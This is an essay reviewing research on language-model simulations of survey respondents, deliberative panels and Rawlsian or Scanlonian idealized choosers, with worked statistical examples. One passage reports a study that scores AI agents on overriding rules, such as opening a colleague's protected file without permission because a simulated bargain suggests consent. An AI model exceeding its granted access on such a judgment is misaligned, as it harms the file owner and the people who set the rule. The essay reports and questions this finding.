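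*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) lists the work as a 2023 workshop paper, so its models are older than the 2025 date suggests. A full stand-in would also have to write the opening opinion. Jarrett and colleagues intend the models for testing decision procedures before real use. They say that people must evaluate the results, and they do not advocate replacing the people accountable for a decision with models.

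### Giving participants their opinions

Some researchers avoid the problem of representing a public by assigning opinions to the simulated participants. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) studies online polls in which voters can attach a reason to their vote, write a new one, or link one reason to another as support or rebuttal. With thousands of reasons on the site, each voter can read only a few, so the designers must decide which to show.

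Their simulator gives each voter an opinion drawn at random between −1 and 1. Voters above zero vote yes, and those below vote no. The researchers also set the chance that a voter writes a new reason or reuses one from the list, and how many reasons the list contains. They measure coverage, which for each side of the question is

coverage = (distinct reasons shown to the voter) / (distinct reasons anyone has given so far)

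If voters have given 20 different reasons for a congestion charge, and the five texts shown to the next voter contain 12 of them, coverage is 60%. The researchers varied the settings over 400 experiments and also simulated attacks. In one attack, coordinated voters flooded the poll to change which reasons others saw, and coverage collapsed. The poll resisted this attack much better when it gave more weight to links that many voters had proposed than when it treated all links alike.

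The results are about the rule for choosing reasons, so these voters don't need to resemble the shareholders of a real company. Alssadi and colleagues prefer fixed settings to having a language model generate each voter, because fixed settings let them change one thing at a time. The simulation still makes assumptions about behaviour, such as how often people write something new, and the findings might not hold for voters who behave outside the range the researchers tried.

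Someone designing a mini-public could use the same method to check a voting rule. The designer could give 10 of 100 participants a strong objection to a proposal and the other 90 mild support, then run the ranked and quadratic votes that Leike discusses. The results would show whether each rule lets a strong minority objection affect the decision. They would not show how many real people hold the objection, but this check doesn't require that information.

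## How far data from real people can correct a simulation

In the Shin-Kori experiment, the simulated panels came closer to the real one when the researchers told each simulated participant which side the corresponding real respondent had chosen. Other researchers have used much more real data. Some put far more information about each person into the prompt, some train the model on real answers, and some correct the simulation's totals afterwards.

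### Interviews in place of personas

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults from their own accounts of their lives. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life story and their views on current issues, with follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. For each participant, the model received the material collected from that person, except the answers it had to predict, and an instruction to imitate them.

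| Basis for predicting a person's survey answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People contradicted themselves on about one question in five, so a simulation can hardly be expected to do much better than 79.5%. Some reports therefore divide a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency, and Ku and colleagues quote 85% from the 2024 version. But always choosing the most common answer would score 75% on that measure. It is more informative to measure how much of the 20-point gap between that baseline's raw accuracy and people's own consistency a simulation closes. Simulations given demographic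 attributes close about 1 point, those given the interview 10, and those given both the interview and survey answers 13.5.

The result for the self-written paragraph counts against Leike's plan to have each participant write a page or two about their background. But when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words, or two or three pages, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. A short background may be enough if it covers as many subjects as the interview did, but people writing freely about themselves may not cover that many.

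This is partly because the interviews contain many of the answers. The researchers had removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still included a direct answer to about one scored question in ten, and grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work.

Richer information also made the simulated population more realistic, but not fully realistic. The simulated answers had 70% of the spread of the real answers when the model knew only demographic attributes, and 87% when it had the interview and survey answers. The average strength of the correlation between two attitudes was 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 in the demographic simulation and 0.21 in the richer one. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict individuals well and still understate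 how much people vary and overstate how closely their attitudes go together. A simulated debate on the congestion charge would then include too few people with unexpected combinations of views, such as a conservative shopkeeper who wants the charge.

The interviews did not help with the economic games, in which people decided how much to share, whom to trust and whether to cooperate. The richer simulations were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone, and they still made more self-interested choices than people did. This is worrying for anyone who wants to simulate a choice of principles of justice, because dividing money resembles that choice more than most survey questions do.

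Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### Training on real answers

Prompting leaves the model unchanged. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, with answers broken down by 22 groups such as Southerners or college graduates. For each question and group, they moved the model's answer probabilities towards the real share of people who chose each answer, with the heaviest penalties for giving little probability to a popular answer. The model therefore learned from the whole range of a group's answers instead of only the most common one.

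The researchers then tested the models on Pew questions about subjects left out of the training, measuring the distance from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Assuming that every answer was equally popular gave a distance of 0.178. The best result from prompting alone was 0.138, with Llama 3 70B, and training reduced the same model's distance to 0.094. The improvement was similar on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs, and for groups that the training data had not included, such as people over 65. Naming an education level in the prompt moved Llama 2 towards the real answers of people with that education only after training, but it then worked even for levels the model had not been trained on.

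Two samples of real people from the same group differ by about 0.031, so the trained model was still three times as far from the real answers as another human sample would be. More data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the data gave about three-quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their smaller models would need 25 times as much data, roughly 80,000 survey questions, to reach 0.07. They do not establish when the models will stop handling new questions well, and they did not test combinations of identities or changes of opinion over time.

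Training can also use people's choices in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments they compared. It also did well when the researchers replaced the spaceships in a task's story with magic carpets, added a third option to a choice between two, or tested it on logical reasoning, which was not in the training data. When it played one learning task by itself, its runs showed much the same mixture of strategies as human players. This is encouraging because many other simulations have shown too little variety.

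These tasks mostly test learning, memory and decisions, so they do not show how well Centaur would predict opinions on a tax. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts well but questions whether this shows that it works like the human mind. As with Jarrett and colleagues' substitutes, this doubt matters most for theories such as Scanlon's, which depend on people's reasons.

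Other work suggests that better training methods need fewer human answers. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a method by Huang and colleagues that reduced the real data required by 53 to 69%. It also cites Kolluri and colleagues, who trained models on 2.9 million responses from social science experiments. These models had 26 to 30% less error than GPT-4o on experiments outside the training data.

Training and interviews work well together. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the questions it would predict. With the interviews and survey answers, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in the study. With demographic attributes alone, the trained model reached 62.2%.

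### Correcting the total

A researcher can also accept that the simulation is wrong, measure the error on a small group of real people and subtract it. This is the idea behind *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), a general statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. For an average, the rectified estimate is

estimate = mean of the simulated answers + mean of (real answer − simulated answer), taken over the people who have both

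Suppose a model simulates 10,000 residents and 70% of them support the congestion charge. The researcher also asks 200 real residents, chosen at random, and 55% support it. The simulated counterparts of those 200 people, built from their attributes, show 68% support. The simulation is therefore 13 points too high for those 200 people, and subtracting that error from 70% gives an estimate of 57% for the town.

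The estimate's validity does not depend on the model being accurate, but its precision does. The 200 real answers alone have a standard error (the typical error from random sampling) of 3.5 points. The correction is the average of 200 differences between real and simulated answers. If the simulation predicts well who supports the charge, those differences vary little. If it predicts poorly, they combine the variation in the real and simulated answers, so subtracting adds noise. At a correlation of 0.7 between real and simulated answers, the standard error falls to 2.7 points. At 0.4 it rises to 3.8 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulation. In this example, the plain formula matches the precision of the real answers alone at a correlation of about 0.48.

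Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the simulated answers a weight *w*:

estimate = *w* × (mean of the simulated answers) + mean of (real answer − *w* × simulated answer)

A weight of 1 gives the plain formula, and a weight of 0 gives the average of the real answers alone. The best weight for estimating an average is

*w* = Cov(real, simulated) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(simulated)]

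where *n* is the number of real people and *N* the number of extra simulated ones, here 200 and 10,000. The researcher estimates the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of answers vary together, from the 200 people who have both. The table applies this to the example. Its first row uses the correlation of 0.03 that Chuyao Wang found between simulated and real Europeans within the same country.

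| Correlation | Standard error, plain formula | Best weight | Standard error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.8 points | 0.03 | 3.5 points |
| 0.4 | 3.8 points | 0.42 | 3.2 points |
| 0.7 | 2.7 points | 0.73 | 2.5 points |

If the simulation is useless, its weight falls almost to zero and the researcher is left with the result of the 200 interviews. In large samples the tuned estimate is never less precise than one based on the real answers alone, but in small samples the weight is only a rough estimate.

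*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested both formulas on three questions that real Americans had answered: how many calories they ate in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had at their age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. Without correction, four ways of simulating the answers missed the real averages by 35 to 86% on average. The plain formula, using 100 real answers, reduced the error to between 7 and 19%, but its estimates were only about as precise as those from 57 to 68 real answers used alone.

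The tuned weight reduced the error to between 3 and 5%. It also made the estimates slightly more precise, by 14% at best, so simulations of this quality added no more precision than adding 14 real people to the 100 surveyed would have. The average weights were only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so most of the information in these estimates came from the real people.

Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 real answers between training the model and correcting its totals. The same answers cannot be used for both, because a model appears more accurate than it is on answers it was trained on. On the calorie question, the error was lowest when 200 answers were used for training and 800 for correction.

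The guarantee also requires the 200 real people to come from the same population as the simulated 10,000. If they are volunteers who care unusually strongly about traffic, the correction will skew the estimate toward their views. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) advises researchers to justify this assumption from the study's design and their knowledge of the subject, because statistical tests alone cannot establish it.

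### Corrected totals and uncorrected people

Rectification corrects an average but leaves the simulated answers as they were. Suppose half the residents own cars. The model puts support at 60% among owners and 80% among the other residents, while the real figures are 30% and 80%. The overall correction is −15 points. Applying it to both groups moves the owners to 45%, which is closer to the truth, but moves the others from the correct 80% to 65%. Krsteski and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when they shifted simulated calorie figures to match the corrected average. The error fell in six of the seven groups they checked but rose for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A researcher can correct each group separately, but only with enough real answers from each one.

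Individuals are even harder to simulate. The best of the four methods was off by an average of 815 calories per person per day, when the average intake was 1,766. Some of that error is unavoidable because diet varies from day to day. Kumagae and Kaneko found a similar problem with opinions. Matching the share of each answer to the human data did not produce realistic respondents.

Rectification is more useful for a poll than for a debate in which the participants' reasons matter. If the members of a simulated mini-public raise the wrong objections or give way too easily, subtracting 13 points from the final vote will not supply the arguments they should have made.

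### Where the real answers come from

All of these methods need real answers to the question being studied or to a similar one. Interviews help because they contain answers to similar questions, and Suh and colleagues trained their models on thousands of earlier polls. In the Taiwanese survey, the random forest predicted answers on independence or unification far better than the language models did, partly because it used other respondents' answers to the same question.

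Deliberative polls can supply data on real discussion. An organizer could simulate thousands of participants, hold the event with a few hundred real ones, and use the simulation's error on those few hundred to correct the overall result. The plain correction requires only the totals, but the standard error and the best weight require each person's final answer paired with the simulated one. The Shin-Kori committee did not release individual participants' final answers.

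An organizer who has held the event already knows its result quite well, so the main savings would have to come from applying the correction to other questions. That is risky, because a simulation's error may differ from one question to the next. In Krsteski and colleagues' study, simulations based on people's past answers were off by 82% on calories, 50% on living standards and 20% on the Supreme Court. Training on many deliberations, as Leike proposes, might carry over better to new questions, but there are far fewer recorded deliberations than survey questions.

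Nobody can interview the parties in Rawls's original position, or survey people after they have grown up further together. A researcher who simulated 10,000 residents behind a complete veil of ignorance would have the simulated 70%, but no 200 real answers to correct it and no correlation between real and simulated answers to show how much weight to give it.

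## From real people to idealized ones

Nobody can correct a simulation of idealized people afterwards, so it has to be right about whatever the simulated procedure depends on. Different procedures depend on different things, so the most damaging faults also differ.

In Rawls's original position, the same arguments convince every party, so it is not a flaw if a hundred simulated parties all give the same answer. The result depends on the rule by which the parties choose and on how fully the prompt describes the social positions they may end up in.

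Scanlon's test depends on the strongest objection that any individual could reasonably raise. Such objections often come from unusual people, who are the first to disappear when a simulation produces too little variation. The simulation also has to describe people's burdens correctly, because Scanlon compares their reasons for objecting. If a simulated blind citizen objects to a transport policy for reasons that sighted people imagine, the test will include a complaint that blind people may not have.

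Ideal deliberation needs participants who start with different views and change their minds because of what others say. In Jang and colleagues' Korean debates, simulated participants' views shifted about as much whether or not they heard from anyone else. In ideal deliberation, better arguments also persuade more people than worse ones. A researcher could test whether this holds for simulated participants by giving some a sound argument and others a version with an obvious flaw, then comparing how many change sides.

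In extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's AI should hold back where people's extrapolated wishes differ widely, and a simulation with too little spread will overstate how much they agree. Suppose that people's extrapolated ratings of some action would be normally distributed around 65 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 25. About 73% of people would then rate it above 50. If the simulation gets the average right but shrinks the standard deviation to 10, it puts 93% of them above 50. An AI that acts only when at least 90% of people rate the action above 50 would hold back in the first case and go ahead in the second.

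| Procedure | What the simulation must get right | Failures that threaten it most |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | The rule of choice and the description of each social position | Answers that change with the prompt's wording; recall of Rawls's own text |
| Scanlon's test | The strongest objections, with the real burdens behind them | Variance collapse; missing unusual respondents; outsiders' versions of a group's reasons |
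| Ideal deliberation | Varied participants whom good reasons can move | Flattening; drift towards the model's own position; votes that follow the participant's own last speech |
| Extrapolated volition | Where extrapolated wishes agree and where they scatter | Variance collapse, which looks like agreement; errors that grow with each step away from real people |

### Two societies and two rules

Suppose a party behind the veil must choose between two societies, each with three places. The places pay 10, 50 and 90 in the first society, and 30, 40 and 50 in the second. If the three places are equally likely and utility is proportional to income, Harsanyi's reasoning in its simplest form favors the first society, which has an expected value of 50 against 40. The maximin rule compares only the worst place in each society, so it favors the second, where that place pays 30 instead of 10.

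A model that picks the second society may not have used maximin. Extra income usually matters less to someone who already has plenty, and Harsanyi's chooser can take this into account. If utility is the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount, this chooser prefers the society whose three incomes have the larger product. The products are 45,000 and 60,000, so the chooser also picks the second society. A researcher can tell the two rules apart by raising the lowest income in the first society from 10 to 29. That society's product becomes 130,500, so the logarithmic chooser switches to it, while maximin still picks the second society, where the lowest income is 30.

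A general formula covers all these rules. The power mean of a set of incomes *x* is

M(*p*) = (average of *x*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low incomes count for more. The limit at *p* = 0 is the logarithmic rule, and as *p* goes towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest income. In the original example the two societies tie when *p* is about a quarter. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues propose a method that estimates from a small number of comparisons which power mean a chooser follows. This is a better way to learn a model's rule of choice than asking it one question about two societies. They report that language models differ in informative ways.

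The six numbers are not enough to determine whether Rawls would pick the second society. *Breaking the Legend* (2010), an engineering paper on fairness rules, summarizes his three conditions for using maximin: the party does not know how likely each outcome is, the worst outcome under maximin is good enough that the party has little desire for more, and the worst outcomes under the alternatives are unacceptably bad. If the prompt makes the three places equally likely, the first condition is not met. If it doesn't describe life on an income of 10 or 30, we can't tell whether the other two are. A model's choice of the first society in response to this prompt therefore doesn't contradict Rawls.

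The model's choice may also come from Rawls's text. *A Theory of Justice* and half a century of commentary connect the phrase "veil of ignorance" with priority for the worst off, so a model can respond to that phrase with a fluent argument for maximin whatever the incomes are. Its choice would then repeat Rawls's conclusion without giving independent evidence that he was right.

### Separating a choice from a quotation

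Recognizable cases affect models' moral answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier study's moral dilemmas with four OpenAI models and four versions of each prompt. One is the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people by sacrificing one. With a prompt reworded to remove a misleading framing and the effect of memorized versions, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100% of the time, and all four models agreed. Under other prompts, the reasoning models mostly refused to answer or gave a non-utilitarian answer.

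Models can respond differently to an experiment even when it appears in their training data. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gives four models a well-known set of games in which one player chooses how to divide money with another. The original study is almost certainly in all four models' training data, but Llama 3 70B seemed to choose more selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek gave more weight to the total payoff.

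A model's answers also depend on whether the prompt tells it to choose for itself or to predict what others would choose. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) measures how much weight models give to another person's payoff compared with their own. Switching between the two kinds of prompt changed this weight, as did reversing the order of the options, but it stayed within the typical human range in every case. The prompts "You are a party behind the veil" and "What would a party behind the veil choose?" may therefore get different answers, although nothing in Rawls's theory implies that they should.

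Neuman proposes several tests that could separate his four explanations for a model's impartial-sounding answers. The researcher would put the same choices to a model with no assigned identity, with an assigned one such as employer or worker, and with the instruction that it does not know which position it will occupy. The further tests vary what the model knows about the society:

- **Invented groups.** The prompt describes groups called Orins, Belans and Taves by their size, income, health, opportunities and exposure to risk. If the model's decision changes when familiar demographic labels replace these names, it is responding to the labels.
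- **Reversed status.** In a fictional society, the group that was dominant in the past is now the poorest, and the group that was marginalized controls most resources. A model that follows Rawls should protect whoever is worst off now.
- **Equal chances against unstated chances.** Some prompts give the model an equal chance of becoming each person, others use chances weighted by population, and others do not state the chances.
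- **Base models against fine-tuned ones.** If priority for the worst off appears only after later training, that training probably produced it.

Neuman's draft reports no results from any of these tests. The test of chances is the most informative about Rawls. Ignorance of the chances is one of his reasons for maximin, so a model that reasoned as he did could well move towards the first society once the prompt stated equal chances. A model that picks the second society under both wordings is therefore not necessarily the more consistent Rawlsian.

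The other tests have weaknesses too. A model can still recognize the veil of ignorance when the groups have invented names, so a researcher should also describe the choice in other terms, such as signing a contract before learning which of three jobs it covers. A base model's answers may be close to an even split because it is not responding to the question's content, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with census questions. An even split would therefore not mean that the model is undecided between Harsanyi and Rawls.

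### Models that have chosen behind a veil

*Choosing Justice*, a 1992 book by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, describes a laboratory experiment in which 34 groups of five students chose among four principles for distributing income. The principles were to maximize the lowest income, which is closest to Rawls's view; to maximize the average income; to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum; and to maximize the average while limiting inequality. The students first practised alone, and were paid according to the principle they chose and an income class they drew at random. Each group was then asked to agree unanimously on a principle, with more money at stake. If a group failed to agree, a random draw settled the payments.

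In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 33 groups of language-model agents. They told the agents to behave like college students, gave them a limited memory and a symbolic bank balance, and had them speak in turn. They left out the students' comprehension test and did not let agents propose new principles. The main run used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Other runs changed the models or the language of the prompts.

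| Groups | Highest minimum | Highest average | Average with a minimum | Average with limited inequality | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini, main run | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Three Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Three other American models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| English prompts | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin prompts | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
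| Spanish prompts | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

Students and agents both favoured a high average with a guaranteed minimum. The agents agreed more often, though with so few groups the difference might be due to chance. Changing the model had a larger effect. The Chinese models chose the most Rawlsian principle in 14 of 33 groups, compared with 1 of 34 groups of students and none of the Gemini groups. With Spanish prompts, 15 of 34 groups reached no agreement. A researcher who had run only one version could have reported either that simulated parties reject Rawls's principle or that nearly half of them accept it.

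Two groups can agree on the shared favourite principle and still choose different societies if they set different minimums. In the example of the two societies, a minimum of 20 rules out the first, while a minimum of 10 allows it, and it then wins because its average is higher.

The students were also not behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. They didn't know their income class, but they knew their sex, talents and convictions, and the examples they studied included the probability of landing in each class. If models' answers match the students', that is evidence only that models can simulate a laboratory experiment. Even that evidence is weak, because the result has been in print since 1992 and the models may have learned it.

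A check specific to Rawls is to compare one agent with a group. If the same arguments convince every party, a group should reach the same verdict as a single party alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found instead that models were more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of several when they discussed a moral dilemma in a group than when they judged it alone. The paper notes similar findings about human groups, so the shift may be realistic, but it would still be a fault in a simulated original position, where discussion should not change the verdict.

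In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave four open models a simpler choice. Each society had a high-income and a low-income group, and the prompt said that the model would be assigned to one of them at random.

| Society | High income | Low income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $35,000 | $42,500 |
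| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

All four models avoided A, which has the highest average. One, phi4, always chose D, as maximin recommends, and two others favoured B or C. B is best under the logarithmic rule, and C is best for a chooser who dislikes risk somewhat more, so those two models could have been following Harsanyi's reasoning with an ordinary amount of caution.

A second survey suggests that positive-sounding labels also influenced the choices. Dong and colleagues gave each society a low, moderate or high level of social mobility, meaning the chance of moving from the low income group to the high one. Everyone in D earns the same, so the three versions of D are the same society despite their labels. The models chose D 190 times out of 400, picking the high-mobility version 145 times, the moderate version 45 times and the low version never. One model, phi4, chose the high-mobility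 version of D all 100 times.

Prompts that mention fairness directly can produce the opposite result. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that several leading models, when told to allocate resources fairly, tended to raise total welfare instead of giving people equal benefits. Their task involved no veil and no risk to the chooser, so the two results don't contradict each other. But together they are a reason not to describe a model as egalitarian or utilitarian based on one kind of question.

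### Simulated bargaining

Another way to approximate an ideal agreement is to simulate people who know their interests and bargain over them. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that AI systems should aim at the agreements that rational parties would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. An exact answer is usually too costly, so the system would choose among cheaper methods, such as following a familiar rule or simulating the negotiation. They measure the value of an agreement by the Nash product:

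mutual benefit = (gain of person 1) × (gain of person 2) × … × (gain of person *N*)

Each gain is the improvement over what the person would have without an agreement. Suppose one arrangement gives three people gains of 1, 8 and 9, and another gives them 4, 5 and 5. The first has the larger total, 18 against 14, but the second has the larger product, 100 against 72, because multiplying penalizes very unequal gains. The system should use whichever method has the highest expected benefit after subtracting its cost. Levine and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could replace mutual benefit with Scanlon's standard of what nobody could reasonably reject, but they do not test that version.

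They tested the idea by prompting models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the colleague who owns it cannot be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating a bargain give the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, the rule forbids something that the affected people would probably agree to because all of them would benefit. Models that followed rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a bargain were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers, and models that first decided which method to use fell between the two.

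The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, and in the hard cases the correct answer is the one that a simulated bargain for mutual benefit would produce. The test therefore shows that models can follow this reasoning when a prompt tells them to. It does not show whether the colleague would in fact consent, since nobody put the cases to people in the colleague's position.

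To apply the rule for choosing a method, a researcher also needs to know how far each method falls short. For a protected file, the researcher could estimate this by asking file owners. Levine and colleagues consider bargaining among actual people especially important in new situations with many parties, and a society's choice of its basic principles is an extreme case.

### The argument from accuracy about real people

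A simulation that is accurate about real people would be evidence about idealized ones if small steps connected the two and a researcher could check the model at each step. For the congestion charge, the model predicts how residents' views will change when they learn that the money would pay for buses. The researcher then tells a random sample of residents this and compares their answers with the prediction. The next step adds a fact about air quality, and so on. If the model predicts ten such changes correctly, on questions it has not seen before, the researcher can place some trust in its eleventh prediction without checking it. This method suits Yudkowsky's Fred well because telling him where the diamond is takes one sentence.

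The method also has the advantage of requiring a model to predict changes. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of changes well but overstated how large they were. A deliberative poll offers a larger change of the same kind to predict.

But errors can build up along the way. Suppose each step adds an error of 2 percentage points. After 20 unchecked steps, independent errors would typically add up to about 9 points, because some cancel, while errors in the same direction would add up to 40. Simulations tend to err repeatedly in the same direction, towards the model's own outlook.

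The order of the steps may matter too. Residents who hear first about the shops that might close could reach a different view from those who hear first about the buses, even after both groups have heard everything. Five facts can come in 120 orders. A researcher can try a few of them on separate random samples of residents, and if the samples reach very different views, there may be no single answer to what the residents would want if they knew all five. A simulation that uses one order would not reveal this. Under extrapolated volition, such scatter should make the AI hold back.

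Even if a simulation were accurate at every step, researchers could check it against real people only as far as human ability goes. Nobody can learn everything that Yudkowsky's AI would know, or grow up again alongside the rest of humanity. Each step beyond that point resembles the checked ones less. Present models also do badly much earlier on this path. A forecast of no change predicted how the Korean panel would divide between the two sides better than any of Jang and colleagues' six models.

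If a prompt skips the steps and has the model answer as a fully informed citizen, the answer may also reflect the views of people who are already well informed. In the training text, these are often educated professionals with interests and values of their own, so the model may describe what they think rather than what a bus driver would think after learning the same facts. Checking this would require giving bus drivers those facts and then asking for their views.

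Rawls idealizes people in the opposite way, by having them know less about themselves than real people do. Researchers can hide a few facts from participants. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) describes an experiment in which people played a harvesting game in groups, on fields of unequal quality. They chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or raise the total harvest. Some chose before they knew their field, and others afterwards. A researcher could check whether a simulation reproduces the difference between the two conditions. But the experiment hid only a player's position in a short game, and players still knew things about their own lives, such as whether they grew up poor.

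A defender of Rawls may reply that a simulation of his parties does not need to be accurate about real people, because the parties' choice should follow from the conditions he sets, and anyone can check the argument line by line. That is a good reply, but it makes the simulated population unnecessary. If a model produces a sound argument for maximin, the quality of that argument doesn't depend on how many personas repeat it.

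Accuracy about real people can make a simulation a worse stand-in for idealized choosers such as Rawls's parties. Real respondents favour the first options on a written list and give answers that sound socially acceptable. A faithful simulation should copy these habits, which an idealized chooser should not have.

### Wiser participants or faithful ones

Leike wants simulated participants to decide as real people would, but he also sees advantages in improving them. Someone who knows nothing about a subject may not know which questions to ask, and the first explanation they hear could push them towards a conclusion. Extra computing time might let a simulated participant act as a cleverer, more thoughtful and more engaged person. A designer could also make participants more willing to compromise, or to talk with groups that the people they represent would avoid. Leike admits that this would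 make the simulation less faithful. He considers it an important, unsolved long-term problem to make participants better at deliberating without changing their values.

Suppose a shopkeeper firmly opposes the congestion charge. A simulated version of him, adjusted to seek compromise, accepts it in return for free deliveries before ten in the morning. The transcript doesn't show whether the real shopkeeper would accept this deal after a calm discussion or whether the designer's adjustment would make any simulated person accept it.

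Whether the adjustment is legitimate depends on the procedure. Scanlon assumes that people want to find principles others could not reasonably reject, so his ideal includes some willingness to look for agreement, as long as the adjustment does not understate the shopkeeper's burden. Habermas's ideal requires that only the better argument move people, and a built-in push to compromise violates it. Yudkowsky's formula includes becoming more like the people we wish we were. It would justify the change only if the shopkeeper wishes he were more accommodating, which nobody can learn from his age, trade and voting record.

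Some scholars of deliberation suggest writing the standards of a good discussion into the prompts, so that the simulated participants gather solid information, name the values at stake, look for a wide range of solutions and weigh their drawbacks. This would probably improve the transcripts, but the participants would be weighing drawbacks because they were prompted to. The result would be weak evidence of whether actual residents would do so, or what they would conclude if they did.

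A researcher can at least keep the two aims apart by simulating a faithful version and an improved version of each participant and publishing both results. If the results differ, the researcher can give the people represented the same information as the improved versions, with enough time to consider it, and see whether their views change in the same way. If the shopkeeper reads the whole exchange and still refuses the early-morning exemption, he may have missed a good reason, or the simulation may have invented a willingness he doesn't have. The simulation can't show which is true, but the researcher can ask him why he refuses.
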